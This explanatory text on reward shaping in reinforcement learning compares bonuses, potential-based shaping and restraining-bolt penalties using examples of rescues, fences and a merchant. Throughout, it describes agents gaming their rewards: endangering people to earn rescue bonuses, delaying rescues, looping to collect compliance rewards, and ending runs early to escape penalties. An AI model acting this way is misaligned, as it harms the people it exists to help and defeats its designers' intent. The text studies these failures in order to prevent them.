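The 0.5 reward for leaving the person in Danger compensates the agent for the delay in getting the deposit back. An agent that rescues the person immediately earns 10. An agent that waits one step earns 0.5 and then 10, which is discounted to 9.5, so its total is also 10. An agent that never rescues anyone earns 0.5 per step forever, which also has a discounted total of 10. The shaping therefore removes the profit from endangering people, but it also leaves the agent with its original preference for walking past them.

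### Why nobody has to decide who caused the danger

The agent loses 9.5 whenever the person enters Danger, even if a storm caused the emergency. The designer therefore doesn't have to trace the cause of each emergency, though the penalty may seem unfair. After an accident, an agent that rescues at once gets back exactly what it lost, so it gains nothing overall from shaping. An agent that caused the emergency and rescues at once also gains nothing from shaping, and it loses further reward for the action that caused the emergency.

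Allowing harm also stops being profitable, because each accident brings a loss that cancels the gain from the later rescue.

Potential-based shaping also removes the profit from delaying a rescue until the injury is worse. Suppose a minor injury has a potential of −10 and a near-fatal one −50, and the first turns into the second after ten steps. An agent that waits earns 50 for the rescue but loses 37.5 when the injury becomes near-fatal. Including the small rewards it receives during the wait, its discounted total is 10, the same as for rescuing the person at once.

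The incentive doesn't appear midway through training, either, as it did after the third rescue with the plain bonus. The Q-learning agent's estimate for a rescue grows in the same way at first, but endangering someone now starts with a loss of 11.5. No policy is worth more than 10 from Danger, so the agent can expect to recover at most 9.5, leaving a loss of at least 2 throughout training.

### Potential as height

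Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave explain potential-based shaping with an analogy from physics. They treat states as points on a graph and possible moves as arrows. The potential is like the height of each point, and the shaping reward is the *gradient*, or the change in height along an arrow, adjusted for the discount. A hiker who returns to the starting point has gone up exactly as far as down, whatever the route. A reward with a positive cycle would require a net climb on a route that ends where it started, which no set of heights can produce.

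Designers can therefore test shaping rewards by adding them up around a loop. Without discounting, if the total for some loop is not zero, no potential can produce those rewards. The strict dog trainer's feedback added up to 2 on one lap of the garden, so no numbering of the nine tiles could produce it.

With discounting, even a proper potential can yield a net gain on a loop, which complicates the test. Khabibullaev and Dandekar calculate that a loop of L steps starting at s₀ earns (γᴸ − 1)Φ(s₀). An agent that starts in Danger, rescues the person and then endangers them again earns about +0.98. But it would earn the same by leaving the person in Danger for two steps, so the loop has no advantage over waiting. Jenner and colleagues therefore compare paths with the same start, end and number of steps, and no potential exists if the totals for these paths differ.

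The Safe/Danger example has four pairs of two-step paths to compare. These are the discounted totals for the extra rewards alone, without the action costs:

| Start and end | Path | Bonus of 10 per rescue | Potential of −10 for Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe to Safe | Wait, wait | 0 | 0 |
| Safe to Safe | Endanger, rescue | 9.5 | 0 |
| Safe to Danger | Wait, endanger | 0 | −9.03 |
| Safe to Danger | Endanger, leave | 0 | −9.03 |
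| Danger to Safe | Rescue, wait | 10 | 10 |
| Danger to Safe | Leave, rescue | 9.5 | 10 |
| Danger to Danger | Rescue, endanger | 10 | 0.98 |
| Danger to Danger | Leave, leave | 0 | 0.98 |

The bonus fails on three of the four pairs, while the potential fails on none. Jenner and colleagues prove that two-step comparisons are enough whenever any two moves from the same state can be followed by moves to a common state. This graph meets that condition, and a designer could run the same check by computer on a larger one.

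### Could some other kind of bonus be just as safe?

The theorem has a converse. If no potential can produce a shaping reward F, then F changes the best policy for some choice of transition probabilities and base reward. *Robusta* (2021), a paper on automated machine learning, states that in such a case no policy that is optimal with the shaping is optimal without it.

Despite the converse, a bonus that is not potential-based can be harmless in some environments. In the Safe/Danger example, a bonus of 0.5 for each rescue leaves the best policy unchanged, because the rescue itself lowers the agent's reward by 1. If a rescue lowered it by only 0.2 and endangering someone carried no penalty, the same bonus would make the cycle profitable. In stating their result, Ng, Harada and Russell note that other forms of shaping may work if the designer makes further assumptions about the environment.

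Their proof covers a designer who knows nothing about how the environment works and so must allow for a jump from any state to any other. Real designers usually know more. Someone building a warehouse robot knows that it can't teleport across the building, even if they don't know exactly where the shelves will be. Jenner and colleagues prove that even with such knowledge, potential-based shaping is still the only safe addition as long as, wherever two different next states are possible, the agent might have separate actions that lead to them. They also require the shaping to be safe for every possible base reward, so a designer who knows the exact penalty for every action may still find a harmless bonus of another kind.

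### What the designer has to get right

A potential can reward a rescue only if its value is different before and after the rescue. The state therefore has to record whether someone is in danger, even when the agent is nowhere near. If the system detects a swimmer only at the moment of rescue, the recorded state never leaves Safe and the rescue earns nothing. If the designer gives the agent 10 anyway, without the matching loss when the state enters Danger, the reward is a plain bonus again and the cycle becomes profitable.

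The agent doesn't need to see the danger. Khabibullaev and Dandekar's agents saw only a small area around them, but the researchers calculated the potential from the whole map. The guarantee still applies, because the rewards cancel on every path, however the agent chooses it. A potential can also depend on the past, as *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows. If a camera has seen a swimmer go under but not come up, the system can keep the potential at −10 even though the water looks calm.

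The discount factor in the shaping formula also has to match the one the agent uses in training. If the designer uses γ₁ and the agent uses γ₂, the effect is the same as adding an extra reward of

(γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′)

to every step of a correctly shaped task. Suppose the designer calculates the shaping rewards with 0.95 and somebody later raises the agent's own discount factor to 0.99. The agent then gains an extra 0.4 for every step that ends in Danger. Its best policy is to endanger the person and leave them there, which is worth 38, compared with 0 for waiting in Safe. Any discount factor above about 0.958 is enough to cause this, so a small and innocent-looking change to the training settings could bring manufactured harm back in a worse form, without the rescue.

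Parr notes that people sometimes leave the discount out of the formula. In this example, that has the same effect as a penalty of 0.5 for every step that ends in Danger. The agent would wait in Safe and rescue in Danger, as the designer wants, but the theorem does not guarantee this result. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* does not claim policy invariance for its rewards written by language models, because those rewards leave out the discount correction and may include other terms, such as penalties for lack of progress.

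If the potential is wrong about how good a state is, the agent may learn more slowly, but the optimal policies stay the same as long as the potential is zero wherever a run ends. Grześ (2017) worked out this condition in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*. An imperfect model can therefore help to build the potential, as a model that processes images and text does in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026).

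A potential may also change over time. Each step then has to subtract the potential that the previous step added, even if the designer has since revised it:

F = γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s)

In *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) use a multiple of the agent's current value estimates as the potential, so the potential improves as the agent learns. They prove that the estimates still converge if the multiple is small, below about 0.026 at γ = 0.95. In tests on 40 Atari games, a multiple of about 2 worked best overall, which their proof does not cover for any discount factor. Many modern methods also train again on stored experience, and a stored reward based on an old potential may no longer cancel against a new one. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) includes such stores among the features of current systems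 that can affect the guarantee.

Even when a designer meets all these conditions, an agent can get stuck in an unprofitable loop. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's lava task, agents with a potential based on the shortest path to the goal learned faster than agents without extra reward. In the wall task, however, some agents with the same potential and a smaller field of view went in loops and never learned to reach the goal. The researchers suspected that the cause was the small reward for standing still, the counterpart of the 0.5 in Danger. They shifted the potential so that standing still brought a small loss, but this did not stop the loops.

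### Turning an existing bonus into a potential

A designer who already has a bonus for rescues might prefer to convert it into potential-based shaping automatically. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues proposed a way to do this in 2015, using the grid where a bonus for every move right or down had made agents worse at reaching the goal. The agent learns a second set of values in addition to its ordinary ones and uses them as a potential Φ(s, a), which depends on the action as well as the state. Once these values settle, the shaping reward for each step equals the original bonus on average. Harutyunyan and colleagues claimed that the method left the optimal policy unchanged if the potential started at zero.

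*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020), which Harutyunyan co-authored, identifies an error in the proof for the 2015 method. When the potential depends on the action, the total shaping reward is −Φ(s₀, a₀), so the agent can change it through its choice of a₀. To recover the original ranking of actions, the agent has to add the potential back to its estimates before it chooses. The 2015 method added back the potential's starting value, which was zero, instead of its current value.

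With a bonus of 10 for each rescue, the uncorrected method would leave all the profit in the cycle. The reward would look potential-based, but the agent would still get a shaping reward of 10 for each rescue and nothing for endangering the person. Starting from Safe, its shaping total would be about 97 if it endangered the person and kept cycling, and 0 if it waited forever.

The error did not show up in the 2015 experiments because they used only good advice. Behboudian and colleagues also found that the method sped up learning when the advice was good. They then tested bad advice on a grid of four squares by rewarding the agent for moving away from the goal. Over 50 runs, agents using the 2015 method failed to settle on the best route, even with more random exploration, while agents using the corrected method found it.

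However, the corrected agents with good advice learned more slowly than agents with no advice. If the advice is always positive, the learned potential becomes more and more negative, so the amount the agent adds back later is lower than the amount that went into its earlier rewards. This discourages the actions that the advice recommends.

Behboudian and colleagues suggested a simpler method, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), which leaves the reward unchanged. The agent learns the value of following the advice separately and uses it to help choose actions, with a weight that falls steadily from 1 to 0 during training. In their tests, PIES sped up learning when the advice was good, and the agent still found the best route when the advice was bad. An agent trained with PIES to rescue people would get plenty of practice early on, but once the weight reached 0, it would rescue someone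 only if the base reward made it worthwhile. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) discusses PIES alongside two newer methods, PBIM and GRM.

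## Can potential-based shaping make an agent behave ethically?

Potential-based shaping has the same limit as PIES, even though its rewards never fade: it can't make an agent keep rescuing people if the base reward gives it no reason to. The argument is short:

- The designer added an ethical bonus because the best policy under the base reward ignores people in danger.
- Potential-based shaping leaves the best policies unchanged.
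- So the best policy with shaping still ignores people in danger.

The Safe/Danger example shows this. With no accidents and a potential of −10 for Danger, leaving the person in danger forever is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.95) = 10, and a rescue is worth 10 − 1 = 9. The difference is the 1 unit of reward the agent loses by rescuing the person. It would be the same with a potential of −1,000, where the values would be 1,000 and 999.

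Here are the values of all four simple policies for an agent that starts in Danger:

| In Safe | In Danger | Base reward only | With a bonus of 10 | With a potential of −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Leave | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Wait | Rescue | −1 | 9 | 9 |
| Endanger | Leave | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Endanger | Rescue | −29.7 | 72.8 | −19.7 |

The potential adds 10 to every policy's return, so it can't change how the policies rank. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, note that potential-based shaping preserves the whole ranking, not just the best policy. The plain bonus does change the ranking, but it puts the wrong policy first.

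Shaping can't even break a tie in favour of rescuing the person. If a rescue didn't reduce the agent's base reward, that reward would make the agent indifferent between rescuing and leaving, and with the potential added, both options would be worth 10.

A designer who wants to keep the potential can dispute the first step of the argument, doubt that real agents ever reach their best policy, or change the formula so that the second step no longer holds.

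### When the base reward already favours the rescue

Some base rewards do favour good conduct, but an agent may have trouble discovering this. Suppose a lifeguard robot gets a reward of 100 for bringing a swimmer ashore, which takes 50 correct moves in a row. The best policy is to rescue swimmers, but a robot that moves at random will almost never complete a rescue, so it is unlikely to learn that rescues are rewarded. A potential that rises as the robot nears the swimmer can guide it there.

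Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved the equivalence between shaping and starting estimates by comparing two Q-learning agents. One receives shaping rewards. The other doesn't, but its estimates start higher by Φ(s) in every state s. After each step, Q-learning corrects an estimate in proportion to an error. For the agent with shaping, the error is

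r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

and for the agent with the different starting estimates it is

r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

These are the same number. If both agents have the same experiences, they make the same corrections, and their estimates always differ by Φ(s). Because Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state, it doesn't change the differences between the actions' estimates. The usual ways of choosing actions, including those that add some random exploration, depend only on those differences, so the two agents behave identically.

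The potential gives the lifeguard robot a first guess that leads to a rescue, and the 100 points confirm that guess. In the Safe/Danger example, the guess that Danger is bad also leads to rescues, but nothing in the base reward confirms it.

The guess has to be good to help. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's lava task, agents without shaping mostly failed because they never found the opening. Of the runs that hit the time limit, 88% ended without a crossing. Agents with the wider view and a potential based on the shortest path averaged 84% success over all of training, compared with 56% for agents without shaping. A potential based on straight-line distance, which ignores the lava, gave no clear benefit.

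Even an ideal potential can fail if it doesn't suit the agent's starting estimates. Müller and Kudenko used the true value of each state as the potential on a 25 × 25 grid, so the best actions earned zero and all others earned less. Agents whose estimates started at 1 or −1 had not settled on a good route after 100,000 steps. Agents that started at 0 learned quickly, and those that started at 0.01 did even better.

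This ideal potential contains no ethics beyond what is already in the base reward. In the Safe/Danger example, both states have a true value of 0, because the agent loses no base reward when somebody is in danger. The ideal potential is therefore 0 everywhere, and so is the shaping reward. Müller and Kudenko similarly note that in tasks with a goal, the incentive to reach the goal has to come from the original reward, because shaping cannot create it.

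Giving the agent several rewards does not remove this limit. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mannion, Devlin and colleagues, 2017) proved that shaping leaves the *Pareto front* unchanged, which is the set of outcomes where no objective can improve without another getting worse. A designer can make people's safety one of the objectives and use a potential to speed up learning, but the potential can't replace the objective.

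### An agent that has not finished learning

Policy invariance concerns the best policy, which many agents never reach. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023) notes that in practice the choice of settings and exploration methods can keep an agent from reaching the true optimum in any reasonable training time. An ethical potential might make the agent behave more ethically in the meantime.

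Potential-based shaping can make an agent behave ethically for a while. Suppose training repeatedly puts the agent in Danger, its learning rate is 0.1, and it picks an action at random one time in ten. If it tries a rescue first, its estimate for rescuing rises to 0.9 and it starts to prefer rescuing. That estimate climbs towards 9. The estimate for leaving the person climbs towards 0.5 + 0.95 × 9 = 9.05, because the agent still expects to rescue the person one step later. Leaving will therefore end up with the higher estimate, but only by 0.05, and only after the agent has tried it about 50 times. Since the agent leaves the person in one emergency out of 20, this takes around 1,000 emergencies.

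Until then, the agent rescues people 95% of the time, but afterwards it leaves them in danger 95% of the time. A designer who stopped training after 500 emergencies would have an agent that behaves well and no warning that further training would reverse its behavior.

A larger potential postpones the change, but not by much. With −1,000 in place of −10, the agent has to try leaving about 94 times, which takes nearly 1,900 emergencies in all. More exploration brings the change forward. So would a better algorithm or a later round of training, both of which are routine for engineers. If the agent's first choice happens to be to leave the person, it may take much longer to start rescuing or never start.

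*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) describes the theorem as "a fixed-point statement, not a convergence-rate statement", meaning that it establishes where learning ends up but not how fast it gets there. A bad potential can slow learning without limit or steer the agent away from the states it needs to explore. The theorem guarantees that a fully trained agent will ignore the person. The agent might behave well during training, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

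### Leaving out the discount

A designer can deliberately break policy invariance by removing γ from the shaping reward, so that the agent earns Φ(s′) − Φ(s) instead of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). With a potential of −10 for Danger, the agent loses 10 when the person enters Danger and gains 10 when the person leaves.

Adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) shows what has changed:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

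The part in square brackets is ordinary potential-based shaping, which does not change the best policy. The remaining term is (1 − γ)Φ(s′). At γ = 0.95, this is 0.05 × (−10) = −0.5 for every step that ends in Danger and 0 for every step that ends in Safe, so the plain difference contains a small state penalty. Khabibullaev and Dandekar use the same split to explain the small reward for standing still.

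Leaving the person in Danger now earns 0, and a rescue earns 10 − 1 = 9, so the agent rescues. Endangering the person costs 2 + 10 = 12. Endangering and then rescuing is worth

−12 + 0.95 × 9 = −3.45

so the agent has no reason to start the cycle. The two actions account for 2.95 of this loss, and the other 0.5 is the charge for one step in danger. The best policy is to wait in Safe and rescue in Danger, which is what the designer wanted all along.

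So a loss on entry and an equal gain on exit can remove the net reward from this cycle and still change what the agent does, because the loss comes first and the gain is discounted more the longer the agent delays. In the earlier case where a minor injury becomes near-fatal after ten steps, with potentials of −10 and −50, rescuing at once is worth 9 and waiting for the injury to get worse is worth about 4.

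Unlike ordinary shaping, the plain difference gives unequal totals in all four pairs of two-step paths, and in each pair the path on which the person is safe after the first step earns 0.5 more. The rescue bonus also gave unequal totals, but it sometimes favoured endangering the person over waiting. An ethical reward has to give unequal totals for some pair of paths, or it couldn't change the agent's behaviour, so it should be judged by which path it favours.

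### How the size of the potential and the discount factor matter

Let the potential of Danger be −b. In a run that never ends, a rescue earns b − 1 and leaving the person for ever earns 0, so the agent rescues whenever b is above 1. Endangering and then rescuing is worth

−2 − γ − (1 − γ)b

which is negative for every positive b. Without accidents, the plain bonus was safe only between 1 and about 3.1, but here the designer can make b as large as necessary, even if some rescues cost the agent much more than others.

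This result is the same for any γ below 1, as long as the run never ends. A larger γ makes the penalty per step smaller but gives later penalties more weight. These effects cancel, so the discounted penalties for leaving the person in danger forever always add up to b.

In a run that ends, the discount factor does matter. Suppose the run lasts 100 steps and the potential returns to 0 on the last one, as the standard rule requires. An agent that has left the person in Danger throughout then gets its 10 back at the end. These are the values for b = 10:

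| Discount factor | Rescue at once | Leave the person for all 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 9 | 0.06 |
| 0.99 | 9 | 3.70 |
| 0.999 | 9 | 9.06 |
| 1 | 9 | 10 |

At γ = 0.999, the agent does slightly better by leaving the person in danger, though a potential of −11 would make it rescue them again. At γ = 1, the penalty of (1 − γ)b is zero and the plain difference is exactly potential-based shaping, so no potential is large enough to make the agent rescue the person.

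Some methods use this last case. *TACO* (2026), a method for training language models to use tools, rewards the difference in potential between two points and notes that with γ = 1 this has exactly the potential-based form. *EvIL* (2024), a method for learning from demonstrations, also uses undiscounted rewards. On the last step it adds the starting state's potential minus the final state's, so the extra rewards always sum to zero. Both methods are meant to leave the best policy unchanged, so this is an advantage for them. But if a designer moved an ethical reward of this kind from a system with γ = 0.95 to one with γ = 1, the reward would lose its effect even though its code stayed the same.

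### Paying for how people fare at the end

Grześ requires the potential to be zero at the end because the total shaping reward over N steps includes γᴺΦ(s_N), and the agent can influence the final state s_N. If final states have different potentials, the agent may aim for the one with the highest potential instead of the one the task rewards. In an example from Grześ, one exit has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has no reward but a potential of 1,000. From a state with a potential of 0, the first exit earns 100 + 10γ and the second earns 1,000γ, so the agent takes the wrong exit whenever γ is above 10/99 (about 0.1). Setting both final potentials to zero solves the problem.

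With an ethical potential, this solution can reward the agent when someone dies. Suppose an untreated person eventually dies and the death ends the run. The final potential is 0, so the shaping reward for the step on which the person dies is 0 − (−10) = +10, the same as for a rescue. If the base reward doesn't count the death either, the agent has no reason to prevent it.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar saw the same effect lead agents into lava during training, although this killed the agent and not a bystander. With the straight-line potential, a step into the lava halfway along the route earned about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earned about 0.12. Early in training, 53% of runs with this potential ended in the lava, compared with 23% without shaping. Entering the lava was never the best choice over a whole run, because reaching the goal earned the same shaping rewards plus the task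 reward.

A designer who cares how people fare can deliberately break Grześ's rule. If the final potential stays at −10 for a person in danger and −50 for a person who has died, the shaping rewards no longer cancel, and their total depends on the person's final condition. This changes the best policy, but the agent still gains nothing by endangering someone and then rescuing them, because the total depends only on the potentials at the start and end.

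However, only the end counts, which creates a new problem. In a run of 20 steps that starts in Danger, with a final potential of −10 for Danger and no risk of death, the agent's options are worth:

| What the agent does | Value |
|---|---|
| Rescues at once | 9.0 |
| Rescues on the last step | 9.6 |
| Never rescues | 6.4 |

The agent's best plan is to leave the person in danger for 19 steps and rescue them on the last. The final reward is the same whenever the rescue happens, and because of discounting, a later rescue reduces the agent's total reward by less. An agent that can see a clock, or has learned how long runs last, could find this plan.

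An unpredictable ending removes the advantage of waiting. If each step has a 5% chance of being the last, rescuing at once is worth 9, waiting one step first is worth about 8.6, and never rescuing is worth about 5.1. The agent prefers to act at once as long as the chance of ending is above about 0.6% per step. The designer must also prevent the agent from ending the run itself, or it could stop when nobody was in danger.

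### What happens when a method converts the bonus automatically

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) presents two general methods, PBIM and GRM, for turning any bonus into one that doesn't change which policy is best. They are meant for bonuses that reward exploration, such as bonuses for visiting unfamiliar places. Both methods give the agent its bonus and later subtract it, scaled up to offset discounting. PBIM subtracts everything on the last step of the run, while GRM can do so after a fixed delay.

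Under PBIM, a rescue on the first step of a 20-step run would earn the agent 10 immediately and lose it about 26.5 at the end. After discounting, the loss exactly cancels the gain, so rescuing someone still leaves the agent worse off. The agent no longer profits from endangering people, but it also has no incentive to rescue them.

This is what a designer wants for exploration. Forbes and colleagues tested it in a small grid world where the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In one of their settings, agents without a bonus hardly ever reached the goal. Agents with a plain exploration bonus took about 60 steps because they lingered to collect more of it. With GRM and a delay of ten steps, the bonus helped agents find the goal, but they then learned to ignore it and took about 37 steps.

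Forbes and colleagues consider the late repayment a strength of PBIM because it makes it hard for the agent to discover that the bonus is "worthless" in the long run. With an ethical bonus, the same delay would be dangerous, because the agent would rescue people during much of its training, and perhaps in early tests, but stop as it learned about the repayment.

The penalty that later cancels a bonus can also become very large. In a run of 200 steps at γ = 0.95, a bonus of 10 on the first step would require a penalty of about 271,000 on the last. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* reports the effect of such growth in Montezuma's Revenge, a long Atari game in which points are rare. Agents with PBIM never scored, while agents with PIES did well at first, but their scores dropped as the weight on the bonus approached zero and never recovered.

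The same paper proposes another method, ADOPS, which keeps separate estimates of the base reward and the bonus. It adjusts the bonus only where the bonus would otherwise change which action is best, rather than taking all of it back. Its most successful version, which phases in the adjustment, scored significantly higher than the plain exploration bonus.

With perfect estimates, ADOPS would cut the rescue bonus from 10 to just under 1. Without the bonus, a rescue reduces the agent's return by 1, so this is the largest bonus that still leaves it preferring to walk past. If a rescue did not reduce its return, ADOPS would leave the bonus at 10 but give the agent 0.5 for every step it left the person in danger, the same amount that the potential of −10 gives, so that both choices remained equally good.

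A designer might apply the adjustment only in Safe, where the base reward's best policy is acceptable, and leave the bonus unchanged in Danger. The agent would still receive 10 for each rescue, but would lose just over 6.55 for endangering the person, enough to cancel the gain from one lap of the cycle. Because ADOPS works from estimated values, the designer would not have to list the harmful acts in advance. But the estimates would have to reflect that an open pool gate leads to rescues. The adjustment would also discourage useful patrols, which the base reward gives the agent no reason to make. The experiments in Montezuma's Revenge did not test a partial adjustment like this.

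## Are penalties for violations safer than bonuses for good acts?

A bonus for repairs can give an agent a reason to break things, whereas a penalty for leaving things broken doesn't, because the agent can avoid it by not breaking anything. But an agent can also avoid penalties without behaving well, for example by staying away from people who need help, ending its run early, or creating a situation that the rule exempts.

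Much of the evidence comes from work on the *restraining bolt*, a device that originally rewarded agents for following rules. Later researchers replaced the rewards with penalties for breaking them.

### The restraining bolt

*Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) describes a reinforcement learning version of the restraining bolt, a device that owners in Star Wars attach to a droid to limit what it does. The paper's bolt is separate from the agent and has its own sensors. It checks events against written rules and gives the agent extra reward when the events satisfy one.

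The rules use *linear temporal logic*, which adds terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. A program turns each rule into a *finite automaton*, a simple machine that moves between a fixed number of states as events unfold. The automaton for the rule "serve the guest a drink and then a snack" needs one state before the drink, one between the drink and the snack, and one after the snack. The bolt passes the automaton's current state to the agent, so the agent can act differently at each stage. De Giacomo and colleagues prove that standard methods such as Q-learning can then find the best policy for the combined rewards, even though the agent has no access to what the bolt's sensors detect.

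In one test, an agent played Breakout, a game in which a ball knocks out bricks. The agent saw only the paddle and the ball, while the bolt tracked the bricks and rewarded the agent for clearing the columns from left to right, which it learned to do. Each run ended as soon as the agent satisfied the rule, so it couldn't collect the same reward repeatedly, but a rule that must hold all the time has no point at which it is satisfied and the run can end.

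### Paying an agent when there is nothing to do

Many norms are conditional. Robohub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025) gives the example that vehicles must stop if pedestrians are at a crossing. In logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so a bolt that rewards compliance also rewards the car for every step with no pedestrians at a crossing. In their 2024 experiments, Neufeld and colleagues found that agents went round in cycles to make their runs longer and collect more of these rewards.

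They illustrate the problem with a merchant on a small map, who earns 50 for gathering a piece of ore or wood and 100 for selling it at the market. A norm forbids taking wood from trees, and the bolt pays r for every step on which the merchant doesn't break it. The merchant starts in an area where bandits attack, and can fight its way out or keep making attempts to escape that always fail. With a discount factor of 0.9, its options are worth:

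| What the merchant does | Task reward | Payments for compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Sells ore only | 75.4 | 6.51r |
| Sells ore and forbidden wood | 143.0 | 5.86r |
| Stays with the bandits until the run ends | −10.3 | 7.94r |

The merchant leaves the tree alone only if r is above about 103. But once r is above 60, staying with the bandits is worth more than the honest journey, because the run lasts 15 steps instead of 10, so no value of r makes the honest journey the best option.

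This result assumes that a merchant loses only one reward by taking wood. Neufeld and colleagues write the norm as a rule that must always hold, so one violation should break it for the rest of the run and forfeit all later rewards too. A reward between about 22 and 60 would then work. However, once a merchant had taken wood, it would have no ethical reward left to lose by taking more.

A penalty avoids both problems. If the bolt instead deducts r each time the merchant takes wood, any r above 103, however large, makes the honest journey best. Neufeld and colleagues therefore switched from bonuses to penalties in their *normative restraining bolt*, which describes each norm by what violates it and deducts reward when a violation occurs. They took the idea from the logician Alan Ross Anderson, who analysed obligations as rules whose violation necessarily leads to a sanction.

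### One repair, three rewards

Suppose a robot works in a garden with a fence. Breaking the fence lowers its reward by 1, repairing it lowers its reward by 2, and the discount factor is 0.95. The designer wants the robot to repair the fence whenever it is broken, and could:

- pay 10 for each repair
- pay 10 for every step on which the robot is not neglecting a broken fence, as the original bolt would
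- deduct 10 for every step on which it is neglecting one.

If the fence starts out intact and the run never ends, the robot's options are worth:

| What the robot does | Bonus for repairs | Reward for compliance | Penalty for neglect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the fence alone | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| Breaks and repairs it for ever | 67.7 | 170.3 | −29.7 |
| Breaks it and leaves it broken | −1 | 9 | −191 |

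Only the bonus for repairs gives the robot an incentive to break the fence. The reward for compliance doesn't, because the robot also receives that reward while the fence is intact.

The last two columns always differ by 200. Paying 10 for each step without a violation is the same as paying 10 for every step and deducting 10 for each violation. Adding a constant c to every step's reward adds c/(1 − γ) to the value of every policy in an endless task, so the best policy stays the same. In a run of T steps, it adds

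c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

which depends on T. A positive constant therefore favours longer runs, as with the merchant who stayed with the bandits, and a negative one favours shorter runs. A bonus for repairs is not a constant, because the robot receives it only when it repairs something. No constant can turn it into a penalty for neglect.

Penalties can make an agent end its run too soon. Suppose a storm has broken the fence and repairing it would lower the robot's reward by 50. If the robot has to stay, it repairs the fence, because neglecting it forever would lose 200. But if it can end its run by driving away, it does that instead, because it then loses only 10, for one step of neglect. If the designer rewarded compliance instead, the robot would stay, since repairing the fence and carrying on is worth 150 and leaving is worth nothing. The designer could fix the penalty version by deducting another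 190 if the robot leaves while the fence is broken, which makes leaving as bad as neglecting the fence forever.

A penalty for neglect also doesn't stop the robot from breaking the fence for other reasons. If breaking it opened a shortcut that raised the robot's reward by 3, each round of breaking and repairing would earn 3 − 0.95 × 2 = 1.1. This gain would come from the shortcut, so the designer would need a separate penalty for breaking the fence.

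### Duties that begin when another duty is broken

The duty to repair what one has broken is a *contrary-to-duty obligation*, meaning a duty that applies only when another duty has been broken. In Robohub's driving example, a car should keep 10 metres from the vehicles in front of it and behind it. If the vehicle behind gets closer than that, the car should slow down to leave more room in front.

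If a single formula requires a driver to keep its distance and to slow down if it doesn't, a driver that gets too close has violated the formula whether or not it then slows down. The formula therefore can't guide a driver that has already broken the first duty. The restraining bolt solves this by giving each norm its own reward or penalty. As Robohub notes, the original bolt could do this with rewards, so contrary-to-duty obligations are mainly a reason to score norms separately. The reason for using penalties comes from conditional duties in general.

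Neufeld and colleagues tested their version on a larger map with two dangerous areas. They deducted 5 for entering a dangerous area and 120 for failing to hand over the goods when bandits attacked. The merchant had to cross one of these areas, where it handed over its goods as required. It then avoided the other, although crossing it would have brought in more resources.

This worked because the bolt resets after each violation. Without the reset, the merchant would have lost the same amount whether or not it entered the second area, so it would have had no reason to stay out.

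In another test, the bolt deducted 100 for taking wood but gave the 100 back if the merchant had none yet. The merchant took wood exactly once. The amounts have to match, since giving back 110 would be a bonus of 10 for using the exception. In a third test, a penalty of 50 for reaching the market after sunset made the merchant take a shorter and less profitable route.

All these tests used one small game, and Neufeld and colleagues found the penalty sizes by trial and error. The results therefore show that well-chosen penalties can produce the intended behaviour, but not how easily a designer could find them for a harder task.

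### Calculating the penalties from a ranking

In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025), Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan replaced the guesswork in setting penalties with an algorithm. The designer only ranks the norms. The algorithm treats avoiding violations of each norm as a separate objective, and the agent's task as another. It looks for the policies that violate the top norm least, then among these for the ones that violate the next norm least, and so on, with the task last. It then calculates the smallest penalties that make such a policy the best one for the agent.

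Neufeld and colleagues prove that a policy of this kind always exists, and that an agent will follow such a policy if it learns the best policy under the calculated penalties. If the norms never conflict, the policy minimizes violations of every norm. The proof uses a discounted count of violations, so a later violation counts for less than an immediate one. An agent that can't avoid breaking a norm therefore has a reason to delay the violation, which the designer may not want.

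In the main test, the norm of reaching the market by sunset ranked above the norm of staying out of dangerous areas. The merchant went through the one dangerous area it couldn't avoid, then kept out of the other. The calculated penalties were 15.5 for missing the deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area. The lower-ranked norm needed the larger penalty, probably because breaking it gave access to more resources. A penalty has to outweigh what the agent gains from a violation, so its size doesn't show how much the norm matters.

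For the norms about danger and handing over goods, the algorithm set penalties of 2.9 and 67.7, compared with 5 and 120 by trial and error. The agent keeps separate value estimates for each norm, so a designer can switch a norm on or off without retraining the agent. In one test, permission to take wood began after 15 steps. The merchant passed the first tree, took wood from the second and then obeyed the ban.

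Even on this small map, the calculation for the deadline and the danger norm took about two and a half hours on a computer with up to 256 GB of memory. *Built to Behave* (Tulcan, 2026) adds a version that permits a violation when the values behind the norms justify it.

### Penalties in a larger game

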